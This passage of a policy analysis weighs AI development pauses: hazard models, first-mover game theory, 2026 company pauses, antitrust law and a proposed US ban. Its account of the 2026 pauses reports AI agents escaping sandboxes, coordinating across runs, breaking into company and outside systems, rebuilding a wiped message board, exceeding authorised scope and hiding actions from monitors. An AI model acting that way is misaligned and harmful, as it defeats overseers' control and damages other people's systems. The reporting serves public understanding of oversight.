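Here h is the state hazard of the current model, k is the step hazard per unit of progress, and v is the speed of progress. Each time S grows by ln 2 (about 0.69), the hazard halves. Without safety research, a company that went half as fast would take the same steps over twice the time, so its total step hazard would be unchanged but its state hazard would build up for twice as long. Slowing down reduces the total hazard only if S grows enough in the extra time to offset that buildup.

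Gan's ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, which is about a 4.8 percent chance of catastrophe per month. The final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month if there were no safety knowledge. (Hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1. At a constant 2.82 a month, the chance of catastrophe within one month would be about 94 percent.) The rest is arithmetic:

1. The final model's hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so it has to halve about 5.8 times.
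2. If all compute went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes.
3. Getting below the ceiling would therefore take at least 17.2 months.
4. The company has at most 30 months, made up of the 18 months of full-speed development and the 12 months of permitted delay.
5. Dividing 17.2 by 30 gives 0.57. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

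Reaching a productivity of 0.57 doesn't guarantee success, because a company that spent all 30 months on safety research would never build the final model. In Gan's workable policy, the company does only safety research for a year, then follows its original development schedule a year late, with all its spare compute still going to safety. This requires a productivity of at least 0.69. At that level, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, but customers receive no service for 30 months. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, but a company with no customers for that long would struggle to pay for it.

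A milder policy works if research is as productive as he assumes. The company does only safety research for seven and a half months, then gives about 40 percent of its compute to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers lose about half the value of their services over the first two years but only 4 percent over five years. The remaining risk is again 8 percent.

The most important and least certain number in Gan's model is how much a month of safety research reduces later hazard. He assumes that a month at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. He worked backward from the AI Futures Project's guess that a risk cap could reduce the chance of takeover from 75 to 40 percent, treating the cap as a 12-month pause. Nobody has measured the real figure. Amodei claims that today's models make safety research far more productive, and Gan treats this as a reason for optimism but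 not as a number that a regulator can rely on.

Gan's assumption is also much more optimistic than the one behind the table in the previous section. Removing 8.3 percent a month amounts to about 64 percent a year, whereas that table used 10 percent. At 10 percent, productivity would be about a tenth of Gan's value, far too low to keep both promises. The comparison is a little unfair because Gan's period begins when AI can already do the programming, which should make research faster, but the gap is still large for two figures used for the same unknown.

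Extra compute wouldn't close that gap easily. In Gan's model, giving safety research 20 times as much compute makes it only 2.74 times as fast. He assumes that half the usual progress needs no dedicated compute, since companies learn some things by studying models already in use, and that extra compute brings diminishing returns on the other half.

### A pause with and without safety research

Gan also compares several rules, adjusting each so that no milestone arrives more than a year late and giving each pause its best starting date. The table shows how much each rule lowers the 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The last column covers ten sets of assumptions about safety research and danger, and a negative number means the rule raises the risk.

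| Rule | Fall in risk under the main assumptions (percentage points) | Range across ten sets of assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | 58.6 | 15.3 to 70.9 |
| Pause, with development compute moved to safety research | 54.8 | 20.8 to 67.8 |
| Pause, with all compute moved to customers | 12.3 | 6.4 to 16.7 |
| Monthly risk cap | 10.5 | −24.5 to 73.7 |
| Lag on models used for AI research | 6.8 | −12.1 to 36.0 |

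The risk of a takeover is about 20 percent if a pause moves the freed compute to safety research, and about 63 percent if all of it goes to customers. This is evidence against treating the AI Futures Project's first option as more than a stopgap. It also suggests that the diffusion half of IFP's plan would do little to prevent a takeover, whatever its other benefits.

The risk cap and the lag have such wide ranges because they delay development mostly at the end, when models are most dangerous. If safety research is weak, they keep those models running longer without making them much safer. Minimum shares would also backfire in the extreme case where safety research accomplished nothing, raising the risk by 5.4 points.

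Some safety research also helps companies build stronger models. In one of Gan's ten versions, a fifth of the safety compute advances capability. The pause with safety research then cuts the risk by 48.7 points instead of 54.8, so most of the benefit remains.

### Pausing too late

Gan's timing results seem to contradict Bostrom's preference for a late pause. Under Gan's main assumptions, the best time to begin a 12-month research pause is at the Automated Coder milestone. From month 16.7 of the 18-month period, pausing raises the risk even if the freed compute goes to safety research. By then the current model is already dangerous, so waiting adds a lot of state hazard, and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer. If all the compute goes to customers instead, a pause becomes harmful from month 14.8.

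Bostrom argued for waiting because stronger models make safety research more productive. Gan tests this by letting research become three times as productive by the end of the period, and finds that starting immediately is still best. Knowledge gained early protects more of what follows, which outweighs the slower research. Waiting helps noticeably only if, in addition, half of what researchers learn from early models stops applying to later ones. The best start then moves to month 9.2, and the pause lowers the risk by 47.9 points instead of 44.8, a small gain compared with the benefit of pausing at all.

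The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because the period Gan models begins at the Automated Coder milestone. His "early" pause comes at about the point where the AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing would be good, and his model doesn't cover pausing before then. He also assumes that the danger ends when the final model arrives. If the danger continued, knowledge gained late would keep protecting people, and a late delay would be worth more.

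### Chips that accumulate during a pause

An old objection to pausing is that the supply of chips would keep growing, so companies would restart with far more compute than they had when they stopped, and progress would jump. Bostrom includes this risk, known as a compute overhang, among the ways a pause could backfire. The AI Futures Project worries that compute left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended.

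The effect is large in Gan's scenario, where compute quadruples in a year. If the company pauses for 12 months at the start and then goes back to spending half its compute on capability research, it reaches the final milestone only about five months late, because the extra chips let it make up the other seven.

Gan replies that later development needs a smaller share of the compute. After a year, one eighth of the enlarged supply equals half of the original. A company that limited capability research to one eighth would follow its old schedule exactly a year late. It could use the other seven eighths for safety research and customers, so the growth in compute would help the safety effort.

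This answers the objection only if somebody holds the company to that limit. If a pause simply expired, every company could put all its new chips into catching up, and competition would push them to do so. Anyone who proposes a pause also has to say what companies may do when it ends.

Gan finds that catching up after a pause might be less dangerous than it sounds. Even if safety research accomplishes nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the company afterward spends less time with each dangerous model. But Gan acknowledges a limitation: he assumes that an advance carries the same step hazard whether the company makes it quickly or slowly. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, as people who worry about an overhang believe, catching up could add risk instead.

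### What the proposals provide for safety research

Most proposals for a slowdown say more about what should stop than about the research that should happen meanwhile.

| Proposal | Provision for safety research |
|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Asks developers and independent experts to write shared safety protocols during the pause, and calls for public funding of technical safety research |
| 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* | Makes scientific agreement on safety a condition for lifting the ban, but assigns the research to nobody |
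| Amodei's waiting period | Exempts safety work from the wait |
| AI Futures Project: pause | Requires none in the basic version, since all compute goes to customers |
| AI Futures Project: minimum shares | Requires a share of compute, for example 25 percent, which companies may instead donate to outside safety nonprofits |
| AI Futures Project: nine-month lag | Requires none, but regulators could add a safety minimum |
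| AI Futures Project: monthly risk cap | Sets no amount, but rewards work that lowers the assessed risk |
| IFP's plan | Encourages it as one of two uses for redirected resources |
| Sanders–Casar bill | The sponsors' summary mentions neither funding nor a requirement |

Only the minimum-share proposal would require companies to do a fixed amount of safety research. In the summary Sanders and Casar published, the new federal agency would monitor models for dangerous capabilities and supervise their removal. Companies might do safety research to pass its reviews, but the pause could end before anyone had learned how to control stronger models.

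A minimum share would make companies pay for the research. The public sums under discussion are modest. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and a staff of 184, and reports that the America First Policy Institute has recommended $50 million to $100 million. Only part of this money would go to safety research, because CAISI would mainly evaluate models and advise the government. IFP would also let it subsidize compute for the companies' alignment teams.

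These sums are hard to compare with what the industry spends, because companies don't have to reveal it. IFP finds that US law requires them to disclose little about how they divide their compute. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but he doesn't give a figure. The 5 percent in Gan's model is an assumption.

This lack of information would make a minimum hard to set. The AI Futures Project recommends a trial in which companies have to spend somewhere between 5 and 20 percent of their compute on safety research. A company that already spent 10 percent could meet a 5 percent minimum without doing anything new except publishing its results.

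## Can AI companies slow down without a law?

No law stops an AI company from postponing a training run or moving its chips to safety research, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic did some of both. Both also want the rest of the industry to slow down, but neither can make that happen by slowing down itself. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company that pauses while its rivals continue could lose its place at the frontier and leave the world no safer.

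### The first-mover problem

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or keep racing. The table uses invented scores to show how much each company would like each outcome, with A's score first.

| | B slows down | B keeps racing |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A keeps racing | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by slowing down. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

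The value of racing alone matters more than the other numbers. Company A's leaders might value it at 3 instead of 5, since they may think that an AI system nobody can control would harm its developers too. If q is the chance that B slows down, slowing down is now worth 4q to A, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Slowing down is the better choice whenever q is above two-thirds.

In the original version, a company gains by cheating even when it fully trusts its rival, so a slowdown needs penalties. In the second version, a slowdown mainly needs good information about what the rival is doing. OpenAI's complaint in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, fits the second version better. The company wrote that it increasingly makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

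### What the companies stopped in 2026

The pauses began after an accident in testing. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, in environments supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the agents got around the restrictions, passed messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. Engineers had noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI wiped the agents' message board and restarted its evaluations, the agents built a new one within days.

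According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first responded by stopping every job in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then restarted these jobs one by one.

Separately, on August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the top level on its own scale, in an unreleased model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's rules required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards.

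On August 18 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold until August 28. OpenAI used the time to isolate risky jobs from the internet and expand its automated monitoring. Smaller training runs continued, partly to test the new safeguards. Staff who receive a top-priority alert are now expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

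After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks, Anthropic also suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practice tasks.

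Most of that training had resumed by September 1, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, although some high-risk environments were still awaiting manual review. Anthropic had meanwhile built a classifier, a program that monitors a model's actions and blocks apparent attempts to escape. It had to design the classifier carefully because a model in training can learn to avoid detection rather than to stop trying to escape.

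OpenAI's September pause covered more work but was shorter. On September 20 a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before restarting.

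On September 28, during the same pause, OpenAI called off the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

Anthropic postponed pretraining from November to January without a preceding incident. Amodei said on November 30 that the company would extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reported that the delay had let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company has also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones.

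Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for the whole industry.

### What they had promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used to commit it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change makes the first-mover problem part of company policy, because Anthropic accepts the disadvantage of waiting only when it is well ahead. Two evenly matched companies, which are under the most pressure to cut corners, would have no such obligation to pause.

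In July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by the AI Futures Project. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. Endorsing it was easy because the signatories wanted a way to slow down later, and the letter did not oblige any company to slow down at once. Some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses that followed. It may have helped, but both companies had just discovered that their models were breaking into other people's computers, which would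 have been enough reason to pause without the letter.

After Amodei's September essay, Altman promised that OpenAI would move more slowly than it could, but insisted that pacing did not mean stopping. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that OpenAI now writes a "safety case" before any large reinforcement-learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. The safety case is an explicit argument that the work is safe, but OpenAI itself judges whether the argument holds.

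On September 29, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and a company could do all three without slowing the training of its next model.

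OpenAI's November 30 essay proposes two principles. The first is to limit how much smarter than people AI may become, with the limits possibly rising as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, they would have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

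OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at each of N points in a text, its perplexity is:

exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ]

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would score 1. A regulator could in principle set a threshold on this scale. But according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its figures on internal code, which outsiders cannot check. The essay gives no number for the first threshold and no penalty for crossing it, and OpenAI does not say who would verify compliance.

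### What outsiders can check

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI restarted training on October 1 but did not announce the end of its pause until October 23, three weeks later.

Anthropic's delay is hard to confirm for a different reason. A critic writing at Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The one useful piece of evidence is the prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26, before selling shares to the public, in which it told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model by "more than a month". A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so even this critic believes that something in the schedule moved. The 14-day wait has even less support, because Anthropic has not said that anyone will check it or publish a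 record of which jobs used the new model.

Embedded evaluators could do much of this checking, because they could see the training schedule, when a run started and which projects were using a new model. Amodei also wants them to judge which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the wait.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic between August and October. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Any agreement on pacing would need measurements like this. However, according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the assessment themselves.

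The safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research found a flaw at OpenAI that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI told the nonprofits it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, praises both companies for letting evaluators in but says they haven't delivered the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that audits will have any means of enforcement, and thinks a company that wanted to game a risk report could do so fairly easily.

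Even an evaluator with complete access could only inspect and warn. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies first publish who has the authority to stop a project and whether anyone has ever used or tested that authority. Later, a contract would give an outsider the authority to stop the work. They ask only for the first step now, because a company can take it alone without slowing down or disclosing how capable its models are.

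### Whether the delays cost anything

OpenAI says its September pause came at "a real competitive cost". Its president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive after the Hugging Face incident, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. The new monitoring, which continues after the pause, takes extra compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it covers.

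Amodei argues that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be about half of it. But the delay covers only one stage of development, and Anthropic can keep improving its existing models during it, so the company may lose less than six weeks overall.

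Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two more models on November 9. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* mentions a Washington Post report that both companies kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown.

Anthropic's stock listing has made critics more suspicious. The company began trading on November 19, after raising $81 billion, and Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches argues that the company's warnings about AI keep coming alongside a product launch or a financing event, and that investors evidently did not see the six-week delay as a cost. It admits that nobody can prove the timing was deliberate.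 The rise in the share price is also weak evidence, because index funds had to buy the stock that day. And Anthropic releases a product every few weeks, so almost anything it publishes will fall close to a launch.

The listing matters more for what Anthropic does next. In its prospectus, the company warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. It has also signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in less than a year, according to an estimate from The Information cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues. With commitments on that scale, Anthropic can probably afford a six-week delay, but a year-long delay would be much harder to explain to its investors.

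Olle Häggström objects that the delays are far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point of no return. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days. Even that probably overstates the delay, because the previous model can keep doing capability research during each wait. Lifland estimates that even waits of 60 to 90 days would gain only about two months.

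Amodei replies that the 14 days are an experiment, that Anthropic may lengthen them, and that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor. He doesn't claim such steps are enough, and wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

Häggström wants Anthropic to stop whether or not anyone else does, because he holds that someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it. Supporters call this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Mowshowitz has defended it. The case for SURA depends largely on whether stopping would raise awareness. If rivals carried on, a company that stopped would mostly remove itself from the race. If its decision alarmed governments enough to restrain everyone, stopping could achieve far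 more than a series of six-week delays. Nobody knows which would happen, because no leading company has tried it.

### Whether rivals followed

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused training in the summer, each mainly in response to break-ins by its own models. Neither made its pause depend on the other's, though it can look as if one company followed the other. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

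The November measures are a clearer test. OpenAI published its essay within hours of Amodei's, but did not include a matching delay in pretraining or a wait before a new model helps build the next. Embedded evaluators did spread, as Anthropic committed to them in September and Altman quickly promised the same. The first-mover problem would lead us to expect this difference, because letting an evaluator in takes some staff time and reduces a company's privacy, but gives up very little of its lead.

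Amodei thinks going first has benefits that a payoff table leaves out. He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, people who care about it choose to work there, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. thezvi thinks this trade-off is a bad one, because Anthropic's rivals copy its speed as well as its safety practices, and he thinks even the best of those practices fall far short.

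### Antitrust law

AI companies could solve the first-mover problem by agreeing to slow down together, but such an agreement may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to postpone their next models, customers would have to wait for better products and the companies would face less pressure to innovate.

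Good intentions are a weak defense in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe construction, but the Court held that defendants cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable. An agreement to slow research can also break the law. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. An agreement to delay dangerous AI would have a better purpose than the carmakers' agreement, so a court might be more sympathetic, but companies would be taking a risk by relying on that sympathy.

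A company that pauses on its own has made no agreement with its rivals, even if they notice and do the same. Companies may also jointly ask the government for a law, so endorsing the July letter carried little legal risk. Altman said in September that OpenAI could start acting without waiting for an antitrust exemption or legislation. That is true of its own safety work, but how rivals could lawfully agree on a common pace remains an open question.

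*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, contains a detailed scheme that runs into this difficulty:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers are notified and pause related work as well.
4. Researchers analyze the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
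5. Work resumes only once the developers meet set safety thresholds.

The third step is the most likely to cause antitrust trouble. In the loosest version of the scheme, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure, so each company could decide for itself. A binding promise to stop when a rival's model failed would be more reliable, but it would also look much more like an illegal agreement.

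Congress could remove the antitrust obstacle by exempting agreements on AI safety. The Defense Production Act already lets the government approve some voluntary agreements between companies for national defense, and this approval gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. The Trump administration used this power in 2020 for an agreement on pandemic medical supplies. The Justice Department could also say in advance that it doesn't intend to sue, but that would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can claim triple damages.

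With permission, companies could share training schedules, agree on a common evaluator and sign a contract with penalties. In the example at the start of this section, a penalty of 3 points for racing would reduce the value of racing alone from 5 to 2, and the value of racing against a rival that also raced from 2 to −1. Each company would then do better by slowing down, whatever the other did.

An antitrust exemption would need limits, because the largest companies could use a "safety" agreement to fix prices or keep out newcomers. It also would not force any company to sign. If xAI or Meta stayed out, the signatories would still face the first-mover problem.

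## What would it take for the US government to impose a pause?

The government could bind developers that refused to join an agreement only through a new law or an existing power that the president was willing to use. One bill in Congress would order a pause, and several others would let an official stop a particular company or model.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has two versions, Sanders's S. 5493 in the Senate and Casar's H.R. 10538 in the House. Both are still in committee, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and separately pause work on "advanced" AI, a much larger category that includes systems companies already sell.

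Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill's pause would start at once and cover systems trained on 10^25 or more operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the threshold in the 2023 open letter, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the bill's threshold is lower. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

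The compute limit would weaken as training methods improved. At the rate Carlsmith cites, a training run just under the limit in three years could match a run that needs about 23 times as much compute today. Efficiency might improve more slowly during a pause, though, because some of the gains come from large experiments that the pause would stop.

The permanent ban depends on the definition of superintelligence, which the sponsors changed within three weeks. In the summary that Sanders and Casar released on September 3, the term included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By September 23, the sponsors' press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, required a system to exceed human performance across most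 domains. Under the earlier definition, a company and a prosecutor could plausibly disagree about whether today's models already qualify.

A system would also count as superintelligence if it had "sufficient capabilities" to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Nobody can safely test for that directly, so regulators would have to infer it from narrower abilities. The bill lists some of these as "superintelligence precursor characteristics" and bans systems that show them. Roll Call gives three examples: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions. Deception is the hardest of these to use as a legal test. Language models already mislead people in some experiments, so the ban could cover existing products if read strictly, but might cover very little if read leniently.

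The bill would forbid developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the rules. Once the pause ended, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable.

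Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and so could some people outside the companies. A company could lose its permission to operate, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and forfeit the assets and intellectual property involved. Unlike the penalties in some rival bills, these are large enough to worry even the richest developer.

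Several AI company employees endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times reported that Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, told its sponsors that a ban would be "a positive change for the foreseeable future". But the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same dangers, praised the sponsors and then asked for "a more measured approach". If a natural ally hesitates, the sponsors will have trouble winning over less worried senators.

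### How long the pause might last

The bill sets no end date. According to Stan, the pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The sponsors' press release has a slightly different condition, that the regulator be "up and running" with rules and a process for reviewing models. Large agencies always have vacancies, so "fully staffed" is a strange condition to put in a law, and companies would probably ask a court to interpret it.

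Getting there would take several steps:

1. Congress has to provide money. The law could include it, but otherwise the department might wait for the next fiscal year, which starts on October 1. Temporary funding bills generally don't let agencies start new programs.
2. The president has to nominate a secretary, and the Senate has to confirm the nominee.
3. The department has to hire people. Federal agencies take about 100 days on average to fill a job, and this one would compete for staff with companies that pay far more.
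4. It has to write rules. An agency normally publishes a draft, takes public comments for a month or two, answers them and issues a final version. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined 16 major rules and found that they had taken about four years on average.

Agencies created by Congress can take very different amounts of time to open. President George W. Bush signed the law creating the Department of Homeland Security on November 25, 2002. The Senate confirmed its secretary within two months, and by March 2003 the department had absorbed most of the 22 agencies it was formed from. It opened quickly because most of its employees already had government jobs and rules to enforce.

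The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created on July 21, 2010, had to build more from scratch. It took over its main powers exactly a year later. Senate Republicans refused to confirm any director unless Congress weakened the bureau, so it had no confirmed director until July 2013. It issued its central rule on mortgage lending in January 2013, two and a half years after the law passed, and the rule took effect a year later. All this took so long even though the bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve and didn't have to wait for Congress to fund it.

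Agencies can write rules faster if Congress tells them to. In October 2006 Congress gave Homeland Security six months to regulate security at chemical plants, and the department published interim rules the following April. Reviewing the plants took much longer, and by the end of 2011 the department had not given final approval to any plant's security plan. An AI department could have the same trouble, since it would need both rules and a working process for reviewing models.

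The following estimate is rough and assumes that some of the steps overlap.

| Step | Quick case | Slower case |
|---|---|---|
| Money | In the law itself | 6 to 9 months |
| Confirmed secretary | 2 months | 6 months or more |
| Enough staff to review models | 6 to 9 months, mostly by transfer from other agencies | 18 months |
| Rules and a review process | 8 to 12 months, using interim rules | 30 to 36 months |
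| Whole pause | About a year | About three years |

The slower case seems more likely because the department would be new and would have no established science of model evaluation to draw on. In that case, if the bill became law in mid-2027, the pause would end in 2030, under the next president. Lawsuits over the rules could lengthen it.

The condition also gives a president who opposes the pause a reason to staff the department. The pause would continue if he refused to nominate a secretary, so his quickest way to end it would be to appoint people who shared his views and have them write lenient rules. A Congress that wanted the pause to achieve something would therefore have to specify the minimum content of the rules, not just require that they exist.

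### Counting votes

Most bills die in committee because the chair never schedules a vote on them. Democrats will choose the chairs when the new Congress meets in January 2027, but that doesn't settle which committee is in charge of AI bills, because they fall under many committees' jurisdiction. For example, the House sent the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* to 12 committees (Congress Docket, 2025). A bill to create a new department would fall under at least as many.

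A single committee for AI would simplify matters, but the chairs of existing committees would lose power. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special panel, and that some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against it. House members can force a bill out of committee if 218 of them sign a petition. Democrats have enough members to do this alone, but they would have to publicly defy their own leaders.

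Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' margins at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and at 56 to 44 in the Senate, which includes independents who sit with them. If every member votes, the number of Republicans a bill needs is:

Republican votes needed = votes required − (Democratic seats − Democratic defections)

With no defections, the numbers are:

| Route | House votes required | House Republicans needed | Senate votes required | Senate Republicans needed |
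|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill that Trump signs | 218 | 0 | 60 to end debate | 4 |
| Bill that the Senate passes without the 60-vote rule and Trump signs | 218 | 0 | 51 | 0 |
| Any bill that Trump vetoes | 290 | 31 | 67 | 11 |

The number of House Republicans needed to override a veto could fall to 28, because the totals leave out three seats that Democrats might also hold. An override would be harder in the Senate, where it needs a quarter of all Republicans, compared with about 18 percent in the House.

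Some Democratic senators would probably vote against the Sanders–Casar bill, which comes from the party's progressive wing and would create a cabinet department. If six did, supporters would need 10 Republicans to end debate and 17 to override a veto.

Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, as both parties have already done for nominations. They could also use reconciliation, a procedure that lets budget bills pass the Senate with 51 votes. But the Senate can strike out any provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and a ban on training runs would almost certainly fail that test. Reconciliation might work for a tax on very large training runs or funding for a regulator. Trump could still veto a bill passed by either route.

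Trump shows little sign of supporting a pause. In September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). At the United Nations the next week, he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. A president can change his mind after a disaster, but supporters of a pause can't rely on that when drafting a bill.

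A more promising approach is to attach AI rules to a bill that the president needs, such as the annual defense authorization. Trump would have to reject the whole defense bill to stop them. He did veto one in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. But those majorities were for the defense bill, and Republicans who disliked an AI pause could insist on removing it before they voted for the bill. This approach suits a short, bipartisan provision much better than a proposal to create a new department.

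Democrats can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without any Republican votes. They could demand the training schedules and safety records that companies don't publish now. These records wouldn't stop a training run, but they would give Congress better evidence for deciding whether to try to stop one.

### Bills that ask for less

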